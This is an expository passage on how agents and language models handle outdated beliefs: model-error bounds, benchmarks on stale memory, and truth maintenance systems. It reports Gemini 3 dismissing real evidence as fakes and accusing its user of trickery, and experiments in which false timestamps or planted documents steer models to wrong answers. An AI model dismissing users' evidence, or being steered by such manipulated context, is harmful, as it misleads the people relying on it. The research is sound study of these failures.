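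|value in the world − value in the model| ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

With the numbers above, the bound is 49.5. An agent that chooses whichever policy looks best in its model can lose up to twice as much, because the model may overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one. With a 1% error in the model, the bound on the agent's loss is therefore 99 out of a possible 100, which is almost no guarantee.

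Some of this is slack in the proof. The usual argument assumes that the model can misplace another 0.01 of probability at every step, and after 200 steps that adds up to more than there is to misplace. Lobel and Parr instead calculate how much the real and predicted distributions must still overlap, which is at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ after t steps. Their bound for a fixed policy is

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

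This gives 33 instead of 49.5, and the bound on the loss from acting falls from 99 to 66. They also prove that the bound for a fixed policy cannot be tightened. In their example, the agent is in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the model, each step has a 0.5% chance of leading to a state with no reward and no exit. The true value is 100, but the model's value is 67 because the small chance of permanent failure adds up over many steps.

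The bounds become useful when the agent looks less far ahead or has a much better model:

| Discount factor | Error ε | Highest possible value | Original bound on loss | Bound from Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.985 |

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the pattern arises because the original bound grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), where 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. The choice of norm also matters. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses total variation, which is half the L1 distance, so an error of 0.01 on that scale is an error of 0.02 here.

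These bounds describe the worst case, so a model with ε = 0.01 may cause no loss. A course lecture by Jamieson at the University of Washington gives an exact formula for the difference in value, which multiplies the error in each probability by the value of the state it leads to. The terms cancel if the model confuses two suppliers whose deliveries are equally useful, but not if it confuses a working freezer with a broken one. An agent's designer would therefore do better to reduce errors between outcomes of very different value than to reduce all errors equally.

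The lemma also requires a limit on the error in every state, including states the agent has rarely visited. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version that relies on the data the agent has collected but adds a term for how far the agent's policy differs from the one that collected it. Neither version covers a stale stock count, because both compare the world and the model from the same starting state.

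### When a small error changes the action

For some decisions, the loss grows gradually with the error. If the agent orders 23 bottles when 24 would have been best, it loses perhaps one sale. For others, a small error can make the loss jump. If the agent believes the shop has 20 bottles when it has 19, it can promise a customer 20 and the shop won't be able to fill the order.

The agent can use its stated limit to decide when to check again. If its count may be off by five, it can accept the order when the count is 25 or more and refuse it when the count is 14 or less. Between 15 and 24, it should count again. Whether a limit of five is tight enough for a decision therefore depends on how close the count is to the threshold.

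Not every threshold needs this care. If the agent reorders whenever the stock falls below ten, a miscount of one bottle may make it reorder at eight or ten instead of nine. This hardly matters, because ordering slightly earlier or later is about equally good. Errors are dangerous when the threshold is sharp and the agent cannot undo the act. Suppose the agent must throw away all the frozen food if the freezer has been warmer than −12 °C. If the true temperature is −12.1 °C and the thermometer shows −11.9 °C, the agent throws away all the food because of an error of 0.2 degrees. Close to such a threshold, the agent should get a reading from a second thermometer or ask a person before it acts.

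### Judging a world model by what the agent does

Developers sometimes use a language model as a world model, to predict the text of the next web page or the next message in a game. They also need to limit its errors, but it is not obvious what to count. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) used a language model to simulate a phone and required at least 90% on two measures of consistency. One was whether the same action with the same settings always had the same result. Across 275 runs, only Claude Opus 4.5 passed both, scoring 93.3% on this one. That measure covers only whether results repeat, so a simulator in which the light switch never worked could still score 100%.

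Comparing the predicted text with the real text would catch that fault, but it gives every word similar weight. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing how the agent would act instead. It calls a world model functionally consistent for a particular agent if the agent would choose each action with the same probability in every predicted state as in the corresponding real state.

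Researchers first showed how badly text comparison can fail. They took pages from WebShop, a simulated online shop, and removed either irrelevant content or the product the agent needed next. A measure of word overlap scored the pages without irrelevant content 0.803 and the pages without the needed product 0.961, so it rated the pages on which the agent's next action would fail higher. GPT-4o, judging the content, made the same mistake. The researchers' own measure scored the two kinds of page 0.763 and 0.100, respectively.

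This measure uses a record of what an expert agent did next and a second language model, called the reference agent. The reference agent calculates how likely that action would be after the real page and after the predicted one. The score is highest when the two probabilities are equal. If the average probability per token is 0.8 after the real page and 0.2 after the predicted page, the score is 0.25. The score is also 0.25 if the probabilities are reversed, so the measure also penalises a world model that makes the task too easy.

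Huang and colleagues then trained world models to maximise this score. To test the models, they let an agent complete tasks inside the world model and replayed its actions in the real environment. They measured what share of the tasks the agent could solve in the real environment still succeeded on replay. On WebShop, this share rose from 0.345 to 0.483 for one small agent, Qwen3-8B, and from 0.760 to 0.840 for GPT-4o. It rose in 13 of 16 combinations of agent, environment and underlying model, and stayed the same in the other three.

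The world model trained on behaviour helped most in detecting false success. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, a very small agent solved none of the 200 tasks in the real environment, but appeared to solve 85 in the ordinary world model and 19 in the one trained on behaviour. The gain for planning was slight. GPT-4o completed 19% of the WebShop tasks without looking ahead, 26% when it previewed its options with the ordinary world model, and 26.5% with the one trained on behaviour.

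Some of these results are based on few tasks. Qwen3-8B solved only 29 of the 200 WebShop tasks in the real environment, so the rise from 0.345 to 0.483 is a rise from 10 tasks to 14. The researchers trained each configuration once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs. Qwen3-8B was also the reference agent in that experiment. When the researchers used Ministral-3-8B as the reference instead, Qwen3-8B's share stayed at 0.345, although the shares of the two strongest agents still rose or held roughly steady.

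For the shop agent, a limit based on behaviour would judge an error by whether it changes what the agent does, regardless of the error's size. A count of 40 when the shelf holds 25 is harmless if the only decision is whether to accept an order for 20. But after accepting the order, the agent will plan as if 20 bottles are left when there are only five, so testing only the next action can miss an error that causes trouble later. The limit also depends on the agent. A world model that omits allergy warnings will pass if the agent never reads them, but it will become inadequate once someone changes the agent to read them.

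## What language models do when old knowledge meets newer evidence

When the shop agent counts the bottles again at noon, it finds five, but the 9:00 reading of 40 is still in its context window and perhaps in its notes. Unlike a Kalman filter, a language model has no formula for combining an old estimate with a new reading. Its next output depends on all the text in its context and on what it learned in training, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether it uses the newer figure.

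### How old the weights are

A model's training cut-off is the date at which its training text ends. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives January 2025 as the cut-off for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released about ten months later, on 18 November 2025. If people use the model at a steady rate for a year after release, the average question will arrive about 16 months after the cut-off.

A model's effective cut-off, the date up to which it is reliable on a subject, can be months earlier than its published cut-off. People keep writing about an event for years, so the training text covers the last few months before the published date thinly. How thinly depends on the subject. News sites cover a national election the same evening, while a small supplier's change of address may appear on one page, months later. Old pages also stay online. If a company replaced its chief executive in December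 2024, a model with a January 2025 cut-off would have been trained on years of pages with the old name and only a few weeks of pages with the new one. It could easily give the old name, even though the change came before the cut-off.

### What year it is

A language model has to infer the current date unless the surrounding software puts it in the prompt. All its training text comes from before the cut-off, so a good guess would add to the cut-off date the months before release and some months of use. Models often seem to assume instead that the present is close to the cut-off.

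The best-known case involves Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who co-founded OpenAI and had access to Gemini 3 a day before its release. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, he told the model that it was 17 November 2025, and it replied that he was trying to trick it. When he showed it news articles, images and search results, it called them AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy then noticed that he had not turned on the model's search tool. Once he did, the model looked up the news, accepted the date and apologised.

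Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* and Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) describe the same incident, but they don't independently confirm it, because all three reports are based on Karpathy's own test. Other users have described similar behaviour. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a request for Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent events. In its summarised reasoning, the model treated the 2025 date as part of a "purely fictional scenario". *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes an earlier model that blamed 2025 dates on a faulty clock in the user's computer. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, on the same forum, reports the same error a year later. These anecdotes make it likely that the error is real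 and recurs in Google's models, but they don't show how often it occurs or whether other companies' models are better.

Bayes' rule suggests why showing the model more articles may not have helped. An article dated November 2025 is strong evidence that 2024 is over only if such an article would be unlikely to exist in 2024. If the model thinks a fake is likely, because a tester might well supply one, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and ten articles are little better evidence than one. Results from the model's own search tool are harder to explain as a trick because the user doesn't supply them, so they serve as a separate check, like the second thermometer in the freezer. This explanation fits the conversation, but the conversation alone can't confirm it.

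A shop agent that is wrong about the year might treat a correct delivery date as a typo, or sell food that expired months ago. Developers can prevent most of these errors by putting the date in the prompt, but the model may not always use it, as Cheng and colleagues found in tests with timestamps.

### When supplied text overrides the weights

Gemini 3's resistance to the articles is unusual. Language models usually base their answers on a plausible passage in the prompt, even when it contradicts what they learned in training.

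*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) used a test made of numbered statements, many of them false in the real world. A higher-numbered statement replaces a lower one about the same fact. One statement names Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, which Pierre Beaumarchais wrote. The researchers gave two open models a statement of this kind with three irrelevant ones, and told them to rely on the statements even when they contradicted ordinary knowledge. Both models answered all 74 questions as the statements required.

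Models also follow false text when they aren't told to distrust their own knowledge. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested this on RGB, an existing set of questions with supporting documents. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, answered 41% of the questions correctly with no documents, but about 9% when given documents with wrong answers. On a second set, a casual blog post was the least persuasive style of false text in all eight comparisons, but the gap between the most and least persuasive styles was at most 19 percentage points for any one model.

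Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that if a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example by stating that crabs have never existed, the model may rely on its training data instead. Google advises developers to tell the model that the supplied text is the only source to trust in that session.

Trained knowledge may also regain influence when the text offers two answers. Poikarayil and colleagues repeated their test but replaced one of the three irrelevant statements with the older version of the fact, so the model saw both Beaumarchais and, with a higher number, Kyd. The prompt still explained that higher numbers marked newer statements. Qwen2.5-7B answered only 33 of the 74 questions correctly, and the larger Qwen3-14B answered 65. In all 50 new errors, the model gave the older value.

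It isn't clear how much of this effect comes from the weights. In the test, Beaumarchais is both the older statement and the true answer, so a model might choose it for either reason. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reversing the order of the statements or using unfamiliar names. They also developed the prompt on the same 74 questions, although they kept it fixed when comparing the two conditions.

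### Conflicts that nobody points out

Conflicts are easy to see between numbered statements, but people seldom tell an assistant which of its beliefs are no longer true. A user might tell an assistant that she cycles to work every day and, months later, that she broke her leg playing basketball. Even if she never mentions cycling again, the assistant should not plan a bicycle commute for her the following week.

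*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit conflict, which occurs when a new statement rules out an old belief, given common knowledge about the world, and nobody in the conversation has openly withdrawn the belief, for instance by saying "I no longer cycle". In a same-fact conflict, both statements concern the same attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a propagated conflict, a change to one fact makes a belief about a different fact false, as the broken leg does with the belief about cycling.

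To build the test, the researchers had a language model invent a person and an early statement, and then write a later statement that conflicted with it. A model acting as judge rejected pairs that were implausible or too obvious, and human experts reviewed and edited the rest. The researchers turned each statement into a conversation and placed both conversations among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens. This produced 400 scenarios on more than 100 everyday topics. Each scenario has three questions, so there are 1,200 in all:

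| What the question tests | Question in the cycling example | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the change | Does the user still commute by bicycle? | Explains that the injury rules it out |
| Resisting a false premise | Since the user rides every day, can you make a maintenance plan for the bicycle? | Points out that the user can't ride at present |
| Applying the change | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | Suggests transport that suits a broken leg |

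The researchers put each question to a model separately, so that an answer to one could not help with another. The plain models had the conversation history in their context windows, although the researchers shortened it for two of them by removing irrelevant parts. The table gives the percentage of good answers for four of the nine plain models and for LightMem, a memory system that runs on GPT-4o-mini:

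| Conflict and question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.4 | LightMem | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fact: recognise | 92.0 | 76.0 | 35.0 | 52.5 | 30.0 |
| Same fact: resist | 30.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Same fact: apply | 71.0 | 39.0 | 29.0 | 23.5 | 11.0 |
| Propagated: recognise | 69.0 | 42.0 | 9.0 | 21.5 | 9.5 |
| Propagated: resist | 14.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
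| Propagated: apply | 55.0 | 23.0 | 17.0 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Overall | 55.2 | 31.3 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 8.7 |

Questions with false premises caused the most failures. On same-fact conflicts, Gemini recognised the outdated belief in 92% of scenarios when asked directly, but accepted it in 70% when the user took it for granted. It did both in at least 62% of scenarios. Without the false-premise questions, its average would be 72%.

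Some of these failures may not be errors about the world. A bicycle can need maintenance while its owner's leg heals, and a model may just be doing what the user asks, but the scoring counts an answer as good only if it shows awareness of the change. Whether the new evidence conflicts with the old belief is also sometimes a matter of judgement. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat, and the benchmark treats this as proof that the user no longer lives there. A long stay in a desert would explain it equally well.

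A small Gemini model graded the answers, which might favour another Gemini model, but it agreed with human graders 95.8% of the time. GPT-5.4 came out within weeks of Gemini 3.1 Pro and scored less than a third as high, so a model's release date is a poor guide to its score on this test. Chao and colleagues tested no models released after March 2026, and later models could score much higher.

To find out when a model resolves a conflict, the researchers also measured attention in two Qwen models. Attention shows how strongly a model draws on each earlier part of the text as it processes a later part. They found little attention from the later conversation back to the earlier one, although one might expect strong attention there if the model revised the old belief on reading about the injury. Attention from the question to the two conversations was much clearer, and correct answers went with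 relatively more attention to the newer one. The models therefore seem to choose between old and new when someone asks, instead of revising the belief when the evidence arrives. The researchers examined at most 20 cases in each group, and attention patterns do not prove what caused an answer.

### Finding the newer note

An agent with external memory has to find the relevant notes before it can choose between them. *MemFail* (2026) describes a memory system that had stored the fact that a woman named Amara writes postcards to her childhood teacher only from her hometown. For a question about a beach holiday, the search instead returned a note that she writes on "certain visits to places". The model answered "maybe" when the right answer was no. Better reasoning would not have helped, because the model had not been given the detail about her hometown.

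Updated facts are especially difficult to search for. Many memory systems use similarity search, which converts each note and each question into a list of numbers and returns the notes whose numbers are closest to the question's. In an example from *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026), an agent has stored that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and, later, that he rides for TotalEnergies. The question "which team does he ride for now?" names the rider but not the team, so both notes match it about equally well. Murshed tested 468 real facts that had changed over time, and similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of them.

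The obvious fix is to sort the best matches by date, newest first. When Murshed sorted the top two this way, a current version came first 92.5% of the time, but only one of the two models that read the retrieved notes improved. GLM-4.6 rose from 61% to 68% correct, while Qwen2.5-14B fell from 56% to 33%. Sorting leaves the old note in the context window, and these models could not see the dates, so they could not reliably identify the first note as the newest.

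Murshed tested how much old notes matter by building two memory systems that returned the same first note for every question. One had deleted the older versions, and the other listed them below the first note. Qwen2.5-14B was right 98.3% of the time with the first system and 32.7% with the second. When Murshed displayed the year beside each note, the model scored 98.3% with both. For GLM-4.6, showing the year reduced the gap between the two systems from 29.5 points to 1.5. Most of the gap therefore came from showing the models several versions without the years they needed to choose between them. The years in this test were correct, and the facts were simple ones such as teams and employers.

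Retrieving extra notes as a precaution can lower accuracy. Poikarayil and colleagues used a keyword search to retrieve either about four or about 34 statements from a store of 455. Both selections included the newest version of the fact, yet Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% with the smaller selection to 32% with the larger one. On questions where the smaller selection already included an older, competing version, accuracy fell from 25.7% to 12.2%. The extra statements seem to have made the already difficult choice between versions harder. With a store of 2,310 statements, accuracy fell from 69% to 58%.

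### Notes that lose the update

Some agents keep one short set of notes and rewrite it as they go. Patel (2026), in *Supersede*, tested the effect of relying on such notes with 78 questions about facts that had changed during a conversation. GPT-5.4 answered 92% correctly when it could see the whole relevant conversation. When it had to read one session at a time and carry forward only 300 characters of notes, about 50 words, it answered 77% correctly. It got 13 questions right only with the full conversation and one right only with the notes. For the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, accuracy fell from 82% to 63%.

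The notes often contained neither the old value nor the new one. When asked where a friend named Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 said it had no information about her. This suggests that much of the loss is ordinary forgetting. Patel did not run the same comparison on facts that had never changed, so we can't tell from the results how much harder it is to keep an update than any other detail.

Patel also tested whether the notes were too short. With GPT-4.1-mini and 25 questions, lengthening the history from about two sessions to about 48 reduced accuracy from 68% to 28%. Giving the agent 24 times as much room for notes left accuracy at 28%, because the agent corrected four wrong answers but got four other questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. A sample of 25 is too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but the extra room clearly did not restore accuracy to 68%. The added sessions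 contained no further updates to the fact being tested, so the agent's difficulty was keeping one fact through a lot of irrelevant conversation.

Training helped a little. Patel rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, for answering with the current value in 2,000 generated conversations. Its correct answers on the 78 real questions rose from 7 to 13, but Patel did only one training run.

### How a false date misleads a model

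If models rely on dates to choose between notes, a wrong date should mislead them. Hu and Ramachandran tested this with four sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion weights. In a typical scenario, the prompt contains a current calendar entry that puts a meeting in Room B and an old stored note that puts it in Room A. The agent must pick one of three rooms, and Room B is always correct.

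A plain old note did little harm. The smallest model followed it 19% of the time and the three larger ones never did. The researchers then varied four features of the note. They removed its "notes" label, dated it later than the calendar entry, attributed it to an official-sounding source, or placed it before the calendar entry. They ran all 16 combinations on 150 scenarios. The effect of a feature is the average rate at which a model followed the old note in the eight combinations with that feature, minus the average in the eight without it. In percentage points, the effects were:

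| Change to the old note | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| False newer date | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| Placed first | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

The false date misled the two larger models far more than the two smaller ones. Hu and Ramachandran found that the larger models read the dates correctly. The effect appeared in full as soon as the note was one day newer than the calendar entry, and a bigger gap added little. The larger models behaved as if they applied the rule that the latest entry wins, which is usually a good rule but fails when the date is false. The smaller models may have been harder to mislead because they paid less attention to dates. The researchers consider this explanation plausible but not proven, since the four models differ in more than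 their size.

Following the newer note would often be right in real life, because someone might have moved the meeting after the calendar entry was made. The experiment therefore measures the harm a false timestamp does, and a memory system can create a false timestamp without any attacker. If the system rewrites its notes at noon and stamps them with the time of writing, a stock reading from 9:00 will appear newer than a count made at 11:55. This is another reason to date a note by when the observation was made. Keeping the note's label also helps. In a separate test of the date effect, restoring it removed the jump.

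The researchers also compared three ways of presenting a conflict. With both items unmarked, the models chose correctly between 37% and 49% of the time. When each item carried its source and time, the two larger models reached 90% and 95%, and the two smaller ones 79% and 72%. When the researchers removed the outdated item beforehand, every model scored at least 95%. This is an upper limit for a real agent, because the researchers already knew which item was outdated. In another test, instructing the models to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes made them follow the old note more often.

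A second set of scenarios gave the agent no current information. For example, it had to book the user's usual airline with only an outdated note to identify it. The models followed the outdated note 92% to 100% of the time. Hu and Ramachandran call this over-trust, but a careful person with only that note would probably have done the same, since nothing in the prompt suggested a change. They also report that letting the models reason at length did not help, but they tested this only on these scenarios, where reasoning could not have revealed the answer. It might still help when newer evidence is present.

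The study covers small models. The prompt was fixed text, so the agent could not check the calendar again, as it should when two entries disagree. The 300 scenarios came from 33 templates, and the researchers reviewed them themselves. A check on three Llama models partly supports the result for dates. The false date raised reliance on the old note by 6 points in the smallest model, 53 in the middle and 41 in the largest. The reversal in the last row of the table did not recur in the Llama models, so it may be peculiar to Qwen.

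### Failing to retrieve, to recognise or to apply

An agent that acts on an old belief may have failed to retrieve the newer evidence, to recognise that the evidence replaces the belief, or to apply what it recognised. We can estimate how often failed retrieval was the cause from Chao and colleagues' figures for LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems they tested.

LightMem got 63% of the recognition questions wrong. The 20 notes it retrieved included the newer evidence in 77.5% of cases, but it still failed in 56.1% of those, or 43.5% of all cases. It had therefore retrieved the newer evidence for about 69% of its wrong answers. The corresponding figures are 77% for the false-premise questions and 63% for those that required applying the change, so missing evidence can explain at most about a third of the errors.

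LightMem failed mainly at recognition, when it stored the new evidence. It recalled the three most similar old entries and decided whether any needed an update. The outdated entry was among them in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of these outdated entries for an update, so it marked the outdated entry in about 2% of all cases. Both versions then stayed in the store. On the recognition questions, the old version came first in the search results 88.2% of the time and the new one 5.2%.

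GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards, made these decisions. A stronger model might mark many more entries, but the design also matters. With the same model, the researchers' own prototype, CUPMEM, scored 68.0% overall by deciding the status of old memories whenever new evidence arrived.

Recognition also depends on how people express the change. GPT-5.4 answered 92% of Patel's questions correctly with the relevant conversation in view, but recognised only 35% of the same-fact conflicts in *STALE*. The histories in *STALE* were much longer, so wording alone may not explain the difference. Memory systems can also miss a change when a later note shortens a name. In Murshed's tests, a system that replaced old notes by matching full names ranked the current fact first 97.2% of the time. This fell to 16.9% when later notes used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, because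 the system no longer linked the new note to the old one.

The strongest models can recognise that a fact has changed and still fail to apply the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of same-fact conflicts but applied the change in 71%. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found a similar gap in agents that use tools. In one set of difficult tasks, the current value was among the retrieved notes in 55 episodes, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them. In tasks that involved several facts, agents with a complete transcript instead of retrieved notes still ignored up to half of the facts they had.

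Ordinary software can fail at this step too. Murshed tested Graphiti, a memory system, on 150 facts. Graphiti marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as invalid, but its default search didn't use the marks and returned a current fact first for only 34.7% of the questions. When Murshed changed the search to use them, this rose to 83.3%, and the accuracy of the model reading the results rose from 59% to 89%.

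Suppose that at noon the shop agent promises a customer 20 bottles, although the till reported at 11:55 that five were left. A developer can first check whether the report was in the agent's context window. If it was missing, the search needs repair. If it was there, the developer can replay the same context and ask the model whether the old figure of 40 bottles is still correct. A wrong answer suggests that the model did not recognise the change, so the memory system should keep the old figure out of the context. If the model answers correctly, that suggests it failed to apply the change, which a program could catch by comparing each promise with the latest count. This test is imperfect because the question draws attention to the old figure, which the customer's order did not do.

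## Withdrawing a belief and everything that rested on it

At noon, the shop agent counts five bottles and gives up its belief that 40 are in stock. But that morning it concluded that it had four days' supply, didn't need to reorder before Thursday and could accept an order for 20 bottles. These conclusions stay in its notes unless something removes them. Which ones should be removed depends on why the old count was wrong and on what the agent inferred from it.

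### Revision and update

In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published rules for how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. If the new information is consistent with what the agent already believes, the agent adds it and keeps everything else. If it isn't, the agent gives up some old beliefs, but no more than it has to. *On the Difference between Updating a Knowledge Base and Revising It* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1991) distinguishes revision, in which the agent learns more about an unchanged world, from update, in which it learns that the world has changed. The 1985 rules apply to revision, but update needs different rules.

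In their example, an agent knows that exactly one of a book and a magazine is on the floor, but not which. A robot then puts the book on the floor. The statement "the book is on the floor" is consistent with what the agent believed, so revision simply adds it, and the agent concludes that the magazine is not on the floor. But the robot's action gives no information about the magazine. Update takes each state that was possible beforehand and changes it just enough to put the book on the floor:

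| Possible state beforehand | Revision | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Book on the floor, magazine elsewhere | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Magazine on the floor, book elsewhere | Rules it out | Changes it to both on the floor |
| Conclusion about the magazine | Not on the floor | May or may not be on the floor |

If the agent had instead looked and seen the book already lying there, revision would have given the right answer. Update also can't repair contradictory beliefs, because it starts from the states the agent considers possible, and contradictory beliefs leave no such states.

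The shop's stock count of 40 may be out of date, or it may have been wrong from the start. If customers have bought 35 bottles since 9:00, the count was right when the agent read it, and the agent should keep any conclusions about the period before 9:00, such as how many bottles the shop sold yesterday. If the agent misread 14 as 40, yesterday's sales figure is wrong too. The agent can tell which happened by rereading the 9:00 output.

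The beliefs that survive a withdrawal can also depend on how the agent wrote its notes. A lecture handout by Nebel, Wölfl and Hué compares an agent that holds two statements, a and b, with one that holds the single statement "a and b". Their beliefs are logically the same, but if both agents learn that a is false and delete the statement that conflicts with this, the first keeps b and the second loses it. An agent that writes "water costs $1 and the shop opens at eight" as one note may lose the opening time when the price changes.

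### Recording the reasons for beliefs

To withdraw the right conclusions, an agent needs a record of what each one depends on. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes a program that keeps such records, called justifications. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester) describes this kind of program as an independent module that maintains the beliefs of a problem-solving program. A justification lists the beliefs that must be present for a conclusion to hold, and sometimes beliefs that must be absent. For example, the agent may conclude that the supplier will deliver on Tuesday because Tuesday is the usual day and the agent has no belief that the drivers are on strike.

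Suppose that the shop agent has recorded its reasons, and at noon it withdraws the first belief in this table:

| Belief | Reason | After the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There are 40 bottles in stock | The 9:00 reading | Withdrawn |
| 2. The shop sells ten bottles a day | Last month's sales | Kept |
| 3. The stock will last four days | 1 and 2 together | Withdrawn |
| 4. There is no need to reorder before Thursday | 3 | Withdrawn |
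| 5. The shop can accept an order for 20 | 1 | Withdrawn |
| 6. A colleague saw bottles on the shelf at 11:50 | The colleague's message | Kept |
| 7. Customers can buy water today | Either 1 or 6 | Kept |

The system follows the records forward from belief 1. Beliefs 3 and 5 lose their only justifications, so the system withdraws them, along with belief 4, which depends on belief 3. Belief 7 also loses a justification, but it has another, so it stays. The agent now has no reason to believe belief 5, but it doesn't yet believe the opposite. It must work out the answer again from the new count of five bottles, which gives no.

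Two beliefs must not be each other's only support. Suppose the shop's website lists 40 bottles because the agent's note gives that figure, and the agent later cites the website as a reason for the note. If the agent then withdraws the 9:00 reading, the note and the website still justify each other, and the copied figure could become permanent. To prevent this, Doyle's system requires every belief to rest on a chain of reasons that does not loop back to the belief itself.

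When two beliefs conflict, the system can also use the records to trace each belief back to its assumptions and reconsider only those. In a later paper, Doyle observed that the method suits all sorts of mental structures as well as beliefs. An agent could therefore attach reasons to its plans and promises. If it has already promised a customer 20 bottles, withdrawing belief 5 won't cancel the promise, but the record would show that the agent needs to contact the customer.

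In 1986, Johan de Kleer proposed labelling each belief with every set of assumptions that is enough to support it. Belief 4 would have one set, containing beliefs 1 and 2, and belief 7 would have two, one with belief 1 and the other with belief 6. To withdraw belief 1, the system ignores every set that contains it and keeps any belief that still has a set left. The agent can also compare plans for 40 bottles and for five without repeating its reasoning each time it switches between them. But the labels can become very large, since 20 assumptions can form more than a million sets.

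### Assumptions that outlive their situation

A truth maintenance system withdraws conclusions automatically, but the agent still has to notice when an assumption has become false. Wray and Laird (2003), in *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution*, studied this problem in agents that divide tasks into subtasks. One example is TacAir-Soar, whose agents fly simulated military aircraft. When an agent meets enemy planes and has permission to use deadly force, it starts a subtask to count the planes on each side. It attacks defensively if the enemy has more planes and offensively otherwise.

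The agent has to remember its count while it identifies planes one by one, so the program stores the count as an assumption. If an enemy plane then flees and the two sides become equal, nothing withdraws the count. The agent continues its defensive attack, although its own rules now call for an offensive one. Programmers could write a special rule for each case like this, but it was hard to foresee every way a change at one level could affect another. TacAir-Soar had over 450 subtasks, sometimes stacked more than ten deep.

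Wray and Laird describe an automatic solution that gave each assumption a list of the facts it depended on in the higher-level tasks. In a flight simulator, this at least doubled the agent's computing time. Memory use also kept growing, because the program had to keep every assumption it replaced in case it needed to restore one.

Their preferred method keeps one list for the whole subtask. Whenever the agent makes a new assumption, the program adds the higher-level facts behind it to the list. If any of those facts changes, the program deletes the subtask and everything in it, and the agent starts counting again. This discards some valid work, but the bookkeeping for a subtask with n items grows at worst in proportion to n instead of n².

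Language-model agents could use the same method when they delegate work. Suppose the shop agent tells a second agent that there are 40 bottles of water and asks it to plan a weekend promotion. If the count turns out to be five, the shop agent can stop the second agent and restart it with the new figure, without working out which parts of the plan depended on the old one. Restarting is sensible if the plan took a minute to make, but wasteful if it took an hour and mentions water only once.

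### Deciding when new evidence arrives

Notes in ordinary language come without justifications, so a memory system has to guess which old notes a new fact affects. CUPMEM, the prototype that Chao and colleagues built alongside their *STALE* benchmark, makes this guess when the new fact arrives. It files notes under fixed headings, such as areas of a person's life. For each old note that the new fact might affect, a language model then keeps the note, marks it stale, replaces it, or marks the present value as unknown.

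To find those notes, CUPMEM searches under the new fact's heading and other headings the change might affect. If a user moves to another city, for example, it also checks notes about commuting. It adds a limited number of candidates from the rest of the store, in case a relevant note is filed elsewhere. When someone later asks a question, CUPMEM treats only the active notes as current and rejects premises that rely on stale ones.

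Using GPT-4o-mini, CUPMEM scored 68.0% on *STALE*, compared with 8.7% for the model alone. Across both kinds of conflict, it averaged 90% for recognising a change, 76.5% for resisting a false premise and 37.5% for applying the change without a prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no memory system, averaged 63% on that last type of question, so CUPMEM's gain came mostly from rejecting beliefs that a question mentioned. Chao and colleagues designed CUPMEM in response to failures on their own benchmark. They fixed CUPMEM's headings before the evaluation and kept them separate from the topics used to generate the test, but a test by another group would be stronger evidence.

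Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, came closer to classical truth maintenance by linking notes with recorded dependencies. In one of their examples, a note about a hotel supports a claim, and the agent used the claim in a decision. The agent then learns that the hotel is sold out. PACMI gives each note one of four states:

| State | Meaning | In the hotel example |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The agent can rely on it now | A similar note that doesn't depend on the old one |
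| Needs verification | Something that supported it has changed | The claim |
| Historical only | Useful mainly for questions about the past | The decision |
| Superseded | New evidence has replaced it | The original note |

The test of PACMI used 100 invented cases with three questions each: one about the present, one about the past, and one with an outdated premise. PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers, compared with 29 for the best alternative. Most of this advantage came from a separate step that checks the question for outdated premises. Without that step, PACMI made 50 errors.

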